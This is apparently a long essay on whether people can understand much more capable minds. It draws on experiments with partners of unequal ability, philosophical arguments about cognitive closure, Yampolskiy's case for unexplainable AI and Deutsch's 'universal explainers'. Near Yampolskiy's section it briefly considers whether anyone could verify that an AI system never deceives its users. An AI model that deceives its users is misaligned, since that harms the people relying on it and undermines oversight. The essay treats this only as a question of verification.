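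| Weaker partner's sensitivity (stronger = 1.0) | Pair that shares confidence | Pair that shares evidence and reliability | Pair that flips a coin when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.65 |

The 41 per cent figure is the point below which pooling confidence does a pair more harm than good. It resembles the sort of limit Towers had in mind, but nothing about the conversation changes there. Discussion gives the pair a tiny advantage at 42 per cent and a tiny disadvantage at 40 per cent. Better communication would remove the limit without making the weaker partner any more capable.

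The experiments fit the formula well. Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight did better together than their better member did alone. In a second experiment, with 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly varied whether one partner, both or neither had visual noise added to their screen. When only one partner had the noise, pairs on average did no better than their better member. Most pairs in which the weaker partner had less than 40 per cent of the stronger's sensitivity did worse than the stronger partner alone. The benefit of working together fell steadily as the gap widened, and the line fitted to the results crosses the break-even point where the weaker partner has about 43 per cent of the stronger's sensitivity.

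In this experiment neither partner could have known who was weaker, because the noise moved from one to the other at random. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) always gave the noise to the same partner and showed both partners who had been right after every trial, so they could have learned who was weaker. The pairs who talked still did worse than their better member. Other pairs could not talk but marked their confidence on a five-step scale that their partner could see. They did about as well as their better member, even though the gap in ability was just as wide.

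When partners had equally clear displays, those who only talked did best, and adding the scale to their conversation made them do worse. The researchers suspect that people in conversation assume the other person's opinion is about as reliable as their own. This assumption saves trouble when it is correct, but when one partner is less reliable, it gives that partner too much influence.

Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, estimated how much weight each partner gave to the other's opinion and compared it with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. In Denmark, Iran and China alike, people gave the two opinions nearly equal weight, however different their abilities were. Weaker partners gave the other's opinion too little weight, and stronger partners gave it too much. This persisted when they were told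 about the gap in ability and when they were paid for accurate joint answers. In Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), Bahrami gives the example of people who live together choosing utility suppliers and dividing the bills. They are likely to give each other's views equal weight, although they might do better to trust someone with far more financial competence.

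Politeness may be part of the reason. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of this research, suggests that members of small groups give every opinion equal weight to avoid conflict or to share the blame for hard decisions. They also come to express similar levels of confidence, which hides differences in ability.

Partners of unequal ability are partly aware of the gap between them, though. *Does interaction matter?* compares the answers pairs reach through discussion with those chosen by a rule that always takes the more confident partner's answer. The rule is as accurate as discussion when the partners are similarly reliable, but discussion is more accurate when they are unequal, because people take some account of how credible their partner's confidence is.

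These experiments test eyesight, which is unusual in that the stronger partner has no reasons to give. Someone who saw the patch in the second display can only insist on having seen it, whereas someone with a better argument can explain it step by step for the other to check. The results therefore apply best to cases where a weaker mind has to accept or reject an answer without seeing the reasons for it.

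### Recognising superior skill

Even when they can examine the work, less able people may be unable to tell that it is good. Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested this at Cornell University in a study published in 1999. Students took a grammar test, and some weeks later the researchers invited back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each graded five other students' tests, chosen to range from poor to excellent.

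The grades that top students gave other students' answers correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for bottom students. Kruger and Dunning then had the students estimate their own standing again. After seeing how others did, the top students raised their estimates towards the truth. The bottom students still thought they were above average, even though they had seen the same good answers.

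To recognise that a sentence is grammatically correct, students need the same knowledge they would need to write one. Dunning and Jeremy Cone later argued that this makes superior knowledge especially hard to recognise, because an answer better than their own looks to people like a mistake.

Critics argue that Kruger and Dunning's best-known result, the inflated self-estimates of poor performers, arises partly from measurement error and from a general tendency to rate oneself above average. The grading result is less open to this objection because the students were judging other people. It is also less dramatic, since a correlation of 0.37 means that the weakest students could still tell better tests from worse ones to some extent. The weaker person should do much better than this when checking an answer takes less skill than finding it, as with a completed jigsaw puzzle.

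### Games between unequal players

Repeated games give some evidence about how well people predict one another, which is a different skill from judging one another's work. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave people a test of abstract reasoning, divided them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group, and had them play the prisoner's dilemma for money within their own group. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They each earn 48 units if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12.

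After each round the game continued with a probability of 0.75, so it lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 units each. A player who defects from the start, against a partner who cooperates once and then retaliates, can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. To see that defecting gains two units in the first round but loses far more later, a player has to foresee the partner's response.

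Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose until it was almost universal among the higher scorers, but declined among the lower scorers. This gap grew from small but persistent differences in how players responded to a partner's earlier cooperation. When the researchers made the games shorter, so that the future mattered less, the two groups behaved alike.

Later experiments also put higher and lower scorers in the same sessions. The lower scorers cooperated more and earned more than when they played only each other, while the higher scorers did somewhat worse. A breakdown of communication would have produced the opposite result. However, the players could not talk, and the game has only two moves, so a lower scorer needed to learn little more than that cooperation would be returned. The two groups were also halves of an ordinary pool of volunteers, so many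 of the pairs must have been close in ability.

### A cost that grows with the gap

None of this evidence shows an IQ difference at which understanding stops. When researchers varied ability directly, difficulty increased gradually with the size of the gap, and how much it increased depended on how the two people communicated. Children with very high IQs do seem to have had trouble finding company, but this eased for many once they were older or had classmates closer to their own level.

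Most of the experimental evidence concerns one of the five abilities, judging whether the stronger mind is right. The games also provide a little evidence about predicting what it will do next. The experiments barely tested whether people can tell what it is aiming at, because the experimenters had told both partners the aim.

Towers's claim depends most on whether people can follow an explanation across a large gap in ability, which, surprisingly, research has not tested directly. A test would be easy to design. People at several levels of measured ability would explain the same unfamiliar idea to listeners at several other levels, who would then have to use it on a new problem. If Towers was right, the listeners' scores would drop sharply at a gap of about 30 points. If understanding gets harder only gradually as the gap widens, scores would decline slowly, and a good explainer might make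 up for much of the decline.

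## The view that some truths are closed to human minds

The people in those studies differed in ability, but all of them had human brains. Some philosophers think the human brain has limits that would keep even the most capable person from ever grasping certain truths, however good the teacher. If they are right, a stronger mind without those limits might act for reasons it could not explain to any human.

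### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gives the best-known argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). It begins with people whose mental age stays at nine throughout their lives. They can talk and they know a lot about the world, but they will never understand the general theory of relativity. If everyone on Earth were like them, nobody would understand relativity or suspect that there was anything to understand, but clocks would still run more slowly near heavy objects, as the theory predicts.

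Nagel then imagines beings as far above us as we are above the nine-year-olds. They could truthfully say that some facts about the world are beyond our understanding. Removing these beings from the world would change neither the facts nor our abilities. So there could be facts that we can't conceive, whether or not anyone else can.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that Nagel's claim is about things people could not learn to conceive unless their mental faculties improved dramatically. It does not cover cases like that of someone who has never seen snow, who may be unable to think of it falling but can learn to. Nagel is arguing against philosophers who hold that whatever exists must be something we could at least come to conceive. To refute them, he only needs it to be possible that something exists that we could not. He is just as cautious in a later passage that The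 Marginalian (2012) quotes, where he calls it "perfectly possible" that our intrinsic limitations put the truth beyond our reach.

The analogy is questionable because there may be no further step like the one from a mental age of nine to an ordinary adult mind. David Deutsch, for instance, thinks people can already understand anything that has an explanation.

### Reasons to expect limits

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure that determines what thoughts it can form. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes his conclusion that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness and dismissed the idea of a mind without it as "just incoherent". His argument applies to every mind, so a more capable mind would have blind spots too, though they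 might differ from ours.

However, a fixed structure doesn't always limit what a system can express. The 26 letters of the alphabet can spell every sentence in English. Boudry and colleagues contrast an adding machine, which can do only a few kinds of sum, with a digital computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Fodor would have to show that human thought is more like the adding machine.

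The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds could solve in principle, and mysteries, which they could not. His example of a mystery for another species is a maze in which a rat must turn right at every prime-numbered fork. Rats can learn many mazes, but no amount of practice would teach them this one, because they have no concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks people do science with a particular mental faculty that, like any organ, suits some tasks better than others. He calls the existence of limits on human understanding a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

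The psychologist Steven Pinker adds an evolutionary reason. Brains use a lot of energy, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to survive and have children, so natural selection did not favor that ability. But they did not need to understand relativity either, and some of their descendants do, so although evolution may make limits likely, we can infer little from it about where they are.

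### Cognitive closure, step by step

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defines a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". M is likewise closed to a theory T when those procedures can't lead it to understand T.

He illustrates this with an imaginary "Humean" mind, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that every idea is a copy of something we have perceived. A Humean mind can form concepts only by copying what it has perceived. It can't perceive atoms, so it will never have the concept of an atom, however long it thinks. It might notice that the pressure in a sealed container of gas rises with the temperature and wonder why, but it could never reach the answer, even though atoms are real.

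McGinn believes that people are in this position with regard to consciousness. His argument has five steps:

1. The brain has some natural property that explains how it produces conscious experience. Otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. Introspection does not reveal this property. People can notice a pain, but not how the pain depends on the brain.
3. Looking at the brain does not reveal it either. The senses present things laid out in space, and no spatial feature of the brain seems able to explain why anything feels the way it does.
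4. Scientists can infer things that they can't perceive, but they infer only what they need to explain their observations. Physical properties are enough to explain what they observe in the brain, so inference will never lead them to the property that explains consciousness.
5. People have no other way of forming a concept of this property, so they are closed to it.

The fourth step seems the most doubtful. Neuroscientists observe brains, but they also ask people what they see and feel, and look for whatever would explain the match between the brain activity and the answers. McGinn considers introspection and observation of the brain one at a time, and his argument is weaker against an inference that starts from both. He could reply that such research produces only more correlations. He may be right, but that is a prediction about neuroscience that his definition doesn't guarantee.

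If McGinn is right, more intelligence would not help. He writes that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts in the same way. He also suspects that the missing explanation is fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language. Cognitive closure, if it exists, puts certain subjects out of reach of the most and least intelligent people alike, whereas Towers expected a limit at a certain difference in IQ.

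McGinn also distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Only relative closure could make a stronger mind hard to understand, because even that mind could not act on a truth closed to every mind.

### The bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel had already described something that people cannot grasp, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own calls. A biologist can learn how the calls work and which nerve cells respond to them, and still have no idea what it feels like to perceive a moth this way. The bat is no more intelligent than the biologist, but it has a kind of experience that the biologist lacks. McGinn notes that complexity is not what keeps us from grasping such experiences. Similarly, a man born blind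 can't grasp what it is like to see red, however intelligent he is.

The bat and the nine-year-olds therefore illustrate different failures of understanding. People might follow a stronger mind's proofs without ever knowing what it is like to be that mind, if it is like anything. A mind could also have experiences just like ours and reason in ways we can't follow.

McGinn uses the bat to support his own argument. A complete theory of consciousness, he argues, would have to explain the experiences of bats, and people couldn't understand that part of the theory because they can't form the concept of those experiences. Nagel is more hopeful. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, he blames "the inadequacy of our present concepts" and thinks that they need to develop.

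### Could there be thoughts that nobody can translate?

The philosopher Donald Davidson challenged the idea of thoughts that humans could never understand in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Suppose explorers meet creatures whose noises they can never translate. To treat the noises as speech, the explorers have to work out what the creatures believe and mean, which already involves translating them. If every attempt fails, Davidson argues, the explorers have no grounds for calling the noises a language.

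Someone might answer that the creatures' sentences could still be true, even if no human could translate them. Davidson replies that we don't understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an account of truth for a language must produce, for each of its sentences, a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

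The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into English. If we could never translate a sentence, we would have nothing to put there. Davidson concludes that we would then have no clear idea of what it would mean for that sentence to be true.

He also rejected the less extreme case in which most of a language can be translated but part of it can't. To translate anything, we have to assume the speakers share most of our beliefs. When a few sentences then make no sense to us, we can't clearly tell whether the speakers have different concepts or different opinions.

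Nagel answers that our general concepts can cover things we have no examples of. Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, quotes Nagel's list of ideas he thinks we understand perfectly well, which ends with "all the things humans are constitutionally incapable of ever conceiving". A philosopher among the nine-year-olds might wonder whether there are things that none of them could ever understand. We know there are, so the thought must make sense. If a theory of language implies that it doesn't, Nagel would take that as a reason to reject the theory.

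The nine-year-olds would also have good evidence that the adults were saying something meaningful, even if they could never understand it. They could watch two engineers exchange sentences about relativity, correct the clocks on a satellite, and produce a navigation system that works. Davidson could reply that this evidence depends on the nine-year-olds translating most of what the engineers say. That is true, but it is also the more realistic case, because someone who meets a stronger mind will probably understand part of what it says.

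Edward complains that Nagel never deals with the argument from Tarski. Edward's own reply is that even if Davidson is right about translation, a truth may be expressible in our language and still be beyond our understanding. In Edward's example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The opponent explains that checkmate was unavoidable within four moves and demonstrates it on the board. The child knows every word of the explanation but can't follow it. A shorter version, in *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, has a child who can follow a checkmate in two moves but not in four.

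Adults have had the same difficulty with chess. Computers have worked out every possible continuation for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of them the winning side needs more than 500 moves against the best defence. Each move is an ordinary chess move, and a grandmaster can play through the whole line, but even the best players can't explain what the moves are for in long stretches of it.

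Neither the child nor the grandmaster is cognitively closed in McGinn's sense, because neither lacks the concepts needed. The explanation is just too long or intricate for them to hold in mind. This seems more likely than a missing concept to keep people from understanding a more capable mind, and Davidson's argument does not address it.

Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, defends Davidson's thesis against the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who imagined superintelligent Martians with a language largely beyond human understanding. Williamson objects that if every truth must be translatable into our language, then what counts as true depends on human abilities. This is a strong objection, because whether the Martians are right about something should not depend on how intelligent humans are.

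### People with tools and colleagues

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry accept that human brains have limits, but doubt that these limits put any truths out of reach. They think McGinn confuses having a true theory of something with having an intuitive grasp of that theory. People can have either without the other. Many people once intuitively grasped the false theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, though many physicists say it makes no intuitive sense.

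Geometry provides a simpler example. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone can count its edges. It has 2⁴ = 16 corners, and four edges meet at each corner. Since every edge joins two corners, the number of edges is

16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only intuition. In their view, he describes how baffled people feel when they try to connect the mind with the brain, and concludes that they can never find the true theory. This criticism is fair to his third step, where he asks readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery and predicts that they will fail. Readers would have failed just as badly to imagine curved space-time. The criticism is less fair to his fourth step, which is about how scientists arrive at new concepts rather than how the concepts feel. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have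 shown only that McGinn's argument for closure fails, not that the human mind is free of it.

Boudry and colleagues point out that arguments for closure usually concern a single brain working alone. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they build instruments that convert it into something they can see. Nobody could model the climate in their head, but people model it with mathematics and computers. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientists involved understand it collectively.

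Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and so could never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. Human biology has hardly changed since, but the report would have been wrong. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a question permanently closed must show that no possible combination of tools, notations and colleagues would help. They expect that if science does reach a limit, progress will take more and more effort but never stop at a definite point. The research on people of unequal ability found a similar pattern, with difficulty increasing gradually as the capability gap grew.

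The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related reply to McGinn. He wrote that once you state a question and say nobody will ever answer it, "you set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong", because you have given people something to investigate.

Defenders of closure have reasonable answers to much of this. McGinn's Humean mind can ask why the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature, but asking brings it no closer to the concept of an atom. Tools might not help it either, because they extend a mind only if it can interpret what they show. A microscope image of atoms would give it only the concept of bumps on a screen. Colleagues might not help, since a million such minds with a well-stocked library would still have only concepts copied from what they had perceived.

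A defender can also say that the history of science is a biased sample, because it consists of questions that people managed to ask, and mostly of ones they managed to answer. If there are truths that nobody can conceive, there is no record of anyone failing to grasp them. The alien anthropologists were wrong about two subjects, but that doesn't show that no subject is closed.

The demand for proof is fair in McGinn's case because he names a particular question and says that people will never answer it. Nagel makes only the general claim that some facts may be beyond us, and he can't be expected to give an example of a fact that no one can conceive of. Boudry and colleagues themselves accept that nobody can completely rule out such facts.

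How much collaboration helps people deal with a stronger mind depends on which of the five abilities they need. A thousand mathematicians could each check a few pages of an enormous proof and together establish that it is correct, but perhaps none of them could explain why it works.

### Yampolskiy's argument about AI

In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the astronomer Martin Rees says some concepts may be as far beyond us as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. He extends the idea of closure to machines, suggesting that very complex things, "whether brains or electronic machines", may never know everything about themselves.

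The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most direct case in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019). He argues that an advanced system will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. If the system gave a completely accurate explanation, people could not completely understand it. The core of the argument comes down to four premises:

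1. A completely accurate explanation of a decision includes everything that contributed to it.
2. For some decisions of an advanced AI system, this means an enormous number of factors, such as the billions of numerical settings in a large neural network.
3. No person can take in that much.
4. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, so it is not completely accurate.

The conclusion follows, and simple arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose a system has 1,000 switches, each on or off, and a person can keep 50 yes-or-no facts about it in mind. The switches have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but 50 facts allow only 2⁵⁰ different descriptions. On average, each description fits 2⁹⁵⁰ settings, so the person can never know the exact state of the whole system.

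But the person can learn any particular yes-or-no fact about the switches, because it takes up only one of the 50 places. Likewise, a national library holds more books than anyone could read, but that doesn't mean any one of them is impossible to read. Yampolskiy's premises rule out a complete account of some decisions, but they don't show that any single important fact about those decisions is beyond human understanding.

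The fourth premise also treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose a bank's AI system weighs 1,000 factors and refuses a woman a loan, and she wants to know whether her postcode was the reason. The bank can change only the postcode and run the system again. If the system now approves the loan, she learns that she would have got it with a different postcode. This explanation leaves out almost everything about how the system works, but it is accurate, and it may be all she needs for a complaint.

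Short explanations can mislead. If the bank told her that her income was too low, when income was one of several hundred small factors and a higher salary would not have changed the result, she would have a false idea of what to do next. Yampolskiy is right to worry about this, but it is a reason to check short explanations and doesn't show that all of them are false.

His conclusion is more plausible for facts that depend on the whole system at once. For example, whether an AI system would ever deceive its users depends on what it would do in every situation it might meet. As in the 500-move chess endings, the explanation may be too long for anyone to follow. People would still understand the claim that the system never deceives its users, but they might be unable to tell whether it was true.

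A system whose aims involved a concept that humans can't form would be harder to deal with, because people couldn't state what it was trying to do. The size of a neural network is no reason to expect such aims. They would require closure of the kind McGinn describes, and even then people might still understand what the system was aiming at. Nagel's nine-year-olds could never follow a physicist's calculation of Mercury's orbit, but they could understand that she was trying to predict where the planet would be, and they could check with a telescope whether she was right.

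## The view that humans can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks humans can grasp any concept that a more capable mind could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online forum discussion, quotes the reply at length. If Rees means that our brains are too slow or too small, Deutsch writes, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper already do. If Rees means that no such help would ever be enough, Deutsch takes him to be claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers as arbitrary as an appeal to the supernatural.

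The second half of this reply is too quick. Nagel's nine-year-olds will never understand relativity, and there is nothing supernatural about relativity. Deutsch would answer that the nine-year-olds are a misleading example, because the ability to explain doesn't come in grades. His argument for this has five steps:

1. Whatever handles information, whether a brain or a machine, does so by computation, and there is only one basic kind of computation.
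2. A universal computer can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. The ability to create explanations is also all or nothing. A mind that has it can reach any explanation there is.
4. Humans have this ability, which makes them "universal explainers".
5. A stronger mind can therefore exceed a human one only in speed, memory and what it happens to know. Technology can add speed and memory, and people can learn the rest.

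Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think as people do. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory.

### What a universal computer can do

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that works on a long strip of paper divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square and follows a table of rules that determines what to write there, which way to move and which rules to use next. With different tables, the machine can add numbers or sort names. Turing then showed how to write a single table that lets the machine read any other machine's table from the strip and do what that machine would do.

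General-purpose computers differ in speed and memory, but given enough time and memory, they can all do the same computations. This is why a laptop can run games written for a 1980s console with which it shares no parts, by working through the console's instructions one at a time. Similarly, a machine that can add but not multiply can still work out 6 × 4 as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6, though it needs more steps.

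A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow Turing's rules too, so people are universal in this sense. Nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine cannot, although no one has proved that there isn't one. Quantum computers do some calculations faster, but they don't compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

The "enough time" that understanding requires can be very long. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. He accepts that people could not solve some versions of it within the age of the universe. Thirty cities have about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to try them all. Better methods solve the problem easily for 30 cities,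 but they too can take impractically long on longer lists.

### Running a process without understanding it

Suppose someone wants to know why a language model chose a particular word, and decides to redo the model's calculation by hand. To produce a word, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the internal settings it uses. A large model that uses 500 billion settings therefore does about a trillion operations. At one operation a second, without sleep, the person would need

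10¹² ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 32,000 years

Someone who correctly did the trillion sums a language model uses to produce a word would learn the word, perhaps "however", but not why the model produced it instead of "but". The reason is somewhere in those sums, but finding it is a separate task, and doing the sums doesn't help with it.

People in the forum discussion make the same objection. One says that with an endless notebook they could probably calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result. Another says they could have learned the individual steps of Boolean logic in kindergarten without knowing what they were for.

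The second step of Deutsch's argument therefore doesn't by itself imply the fifth. A person who simulates a stronger mind by hand acts as its hardware. If a patient student simulated Einstein's brain on paper, the simulated Einstein might understand relativity while the student did not.

Deutsch's own view of apes strengthens the objection. He told the writer Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) that a chimpanzee's brain could probably become the brain of a creative person if surgeons could rewire it finely enough. If he is right, chimpanzees already have nearly all the hardware they need, but they understand no physics because they lack the right program. Humans might likewise lack a program that some stronger mind has. Turing's result doesn't rule this out, so Deutsch needs his third step to do it.

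### Is explanation all or nothing?

Deutsch supports the third step with other cases in which a small change suddenly made a system universal. In one of them, writing numbers, the Romans had to keep adding symbols to write larger numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain arrived in the same way, in what he calls a "jump to universality".

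He is more cautious about this in his book than his conclusion suggests. He writes that other levels are "conceivable", and that he "tentatively" assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it is too weak to support his later statement that there can be "no such thing as a superhuman mind as such".

The number example also shows that a system can be universal in one respect and limited in another. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but they can't express a half without a decimal point or a fraction bar. People who had only counted whole objects might not notice this limit. The case for universality is stronger for computation, because mathematicians have defined it precisely, and several definitions that looked very different turned out to cover the same computations. Nobody has defined explanation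 precisely enough to make the same check.

Whether all humans are universal explainers is also disputed. Patel points out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, which means they may be unable to total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, unless they have brain damage. He thinks the obstacle is their existing ideas and interests, and compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

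Patel objects that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that the twins may share some unmeasured trait that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. This is possible, but he doesn't say what the trait is, and he himself rejects explanations that could account for anything. He doesn't need this reply, because even if some people inherit slower minds or smaller memories, they may still be able to understand everything that others can, given more time.

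Patel also asks what could prove the theory wrong. Deutsch answers that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He argues that claiming something is impossible is worthless without an explanation of why. Mathematicians have such explanations for some limits, because they have proved that no procedure can settle certain questions. Deutsch thinks physicists would still understand a law of nature even if it contained a function that nobody could calculate. They could call the function f(x) and study its properties, though they would be unable to make some predictions.

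### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together achieve far more than any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also thinks much better, in the way that humans think better than other animals. Deutsch's argument allows the first two but rules out the third.

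*How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative forum essay, lends some support to his doubts about the third. It suggests that people may be only somewhat more intelligent than other apes and owe most of their advantage to language, which lets each generation build on the last. A mind can acquire language only once, so AI may not be able to make another advance that large. A critic replies that AI systems could still pass on knowledge far better than people do, because they could copy a trained mind exactly, while a human expert may spend years teaching a student only part of what they know.

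Even if Deutsch is right about the third kind, the first kind could leave people far behind. Harris asked him to imagine machines that think a million times faster than we do, and so do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that they would do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and could take us along with them at that point. But at that speed a year of thinking takes 32 seconds. Deutsch added that slower versions of the technology would come first, and that people could use it to speed up their own brains. This is a guess about the order of inventions. Computers have become enormously faster since the 1940s, but nobody has yet found a way to speed up neurons to match.

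Brain implants would also change what Deutsch's claim means. One person in the forum discussion accepts that a gradually enhanced version of themselves could understand anything, but doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to their present self. If people must become much more like a stronger mind to understand it, Rees may be right about people as they are now.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, jokes that if universal explainers could not be defeated by robots, he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. This is unfair to Deutsch, who never says that universal explainers always win, and who accepts that AGIs could be dangerous. A player who loses to Carlsen may learn afterwards why he lost. But Häggström is right to object to Deutsch's claim that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense", because it often matters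 a great deal who understands something first.

### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind and use at once, is the best-studied possible cause of a limit on understanding. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested it by asking 30 academics and graduate students to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. All the participants had experience reading such data.

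Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose fertiliser adds 10 kilos to a tomato crop in watered beds and 4 kilos in dry ones. The difference, 10 − 4 = 6, measures a two-way interaction. If that difference is 6 in clay soil but 1 in sand, there is also a three-way interaction, 6 − 1 = 5. Season could be a fourth variable and tomato type a fifth. If each variable has two settings, each added variable doubles the number of results to compare, from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. Halford's team chose these problems because they are hard to break into smaller ones, so a reader has to consider all the variables together.

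People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way ones. The researchers concluded that people can handle about four related variables at most. In a news release from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford said that all the levels of complexity were "logically possible" but did not seem "cognitively manageable". The study was small and used one kind of problem. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of other research on working memory, gives a similar limit of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

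An item can hold a lot, however. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who thinks "add all the eggs" instead of tracking each egg. Psychologists call this chunking. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes how people can use it to remember long strings of ones and zeros. Few people can repeat 110010111001 after hearing it once, but someone who has learned a code for each group of three digits hears 110, 010, 111 and 001 as 6, 2, 7 and 1, and has only four digits to remember.

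A person who chunks several things into one stops noticing how they differ. A baker who thinks only of "the eggs" may miss a bad one. If soil and season each affect tomatoes in their own way, a gardener can't combine them into a single variable without losing the pattern.

Notation can deal with cases that chunking can't. Given the 32 results of a five-way interaction on paper, a student can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, then subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue to 4, 2 and 1. The last number measures the five-way interaction. The student has done 31 subtractions without having to think about more than two numbers at a time. She can also explain what the final number means, one variable at a time, though she may never be able to picture the whole pattern. She understands the interaction well enough to find a mistake in someone else's analysis, though this kind of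 understanding may be less useful for coming up with a new theory.

Teaching has extended human understanding even further. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and mathematicians needed until the nineteenth to make it rigorous. Students now learn the main ideas in months. In 1758 the English mathematician Francis Maseres still wanted to get rid of negative numbers, which twelve-year-olds now use easily. Students learn these ideas more easily because they have better explanations, which other people spent generations working out, and not because they are more intelligent than Newton or Maseres.

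This is better evidence for Deutsch's view than Turing's result is, because it concerns understanding and not just computation. But the people who worked out those explanations had the same small working memories as their students, so they had to find steps small enough for humans to follow. A stronger mind might not need such small steps and might never have looked for them. Grandmasters have learned some new concepts from chess programs, so people can at least sometimes break a machine's knowledge into steps they can follow.

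### An "intelligence horizon"

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that physics prevents people from understanding much stronger systems. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. A brain or computer with a limited power supply can therefore process only a limited number of bits a second. Li infers that a mind can take a single step in understanding only if the complexity of that step is no greater than about

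B = PΔt/(kT ln 2)

where P is the mind's power supply, Δt is the time the step takes, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. By complexity Li means Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The steps within this limit make up a mind's "intelligence horizon". A system with far more power has a wider horizon, and Li thinks that it could directly know things that people experience only as an opaque process.

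Landauer's principle is sound, but the limit that Li derives from it is far too high to explain why people fail to understand things. A human brain runs on about 20 watts at about 310 kelvin, so in one second it could handle

B = 20/(1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits

By this formula, a person could take in a 60,000-page book, which contains roughly a billion bits, within a trillionth of a second. But people get confused by a graph with five variables, and overheating does not cause that confusion.

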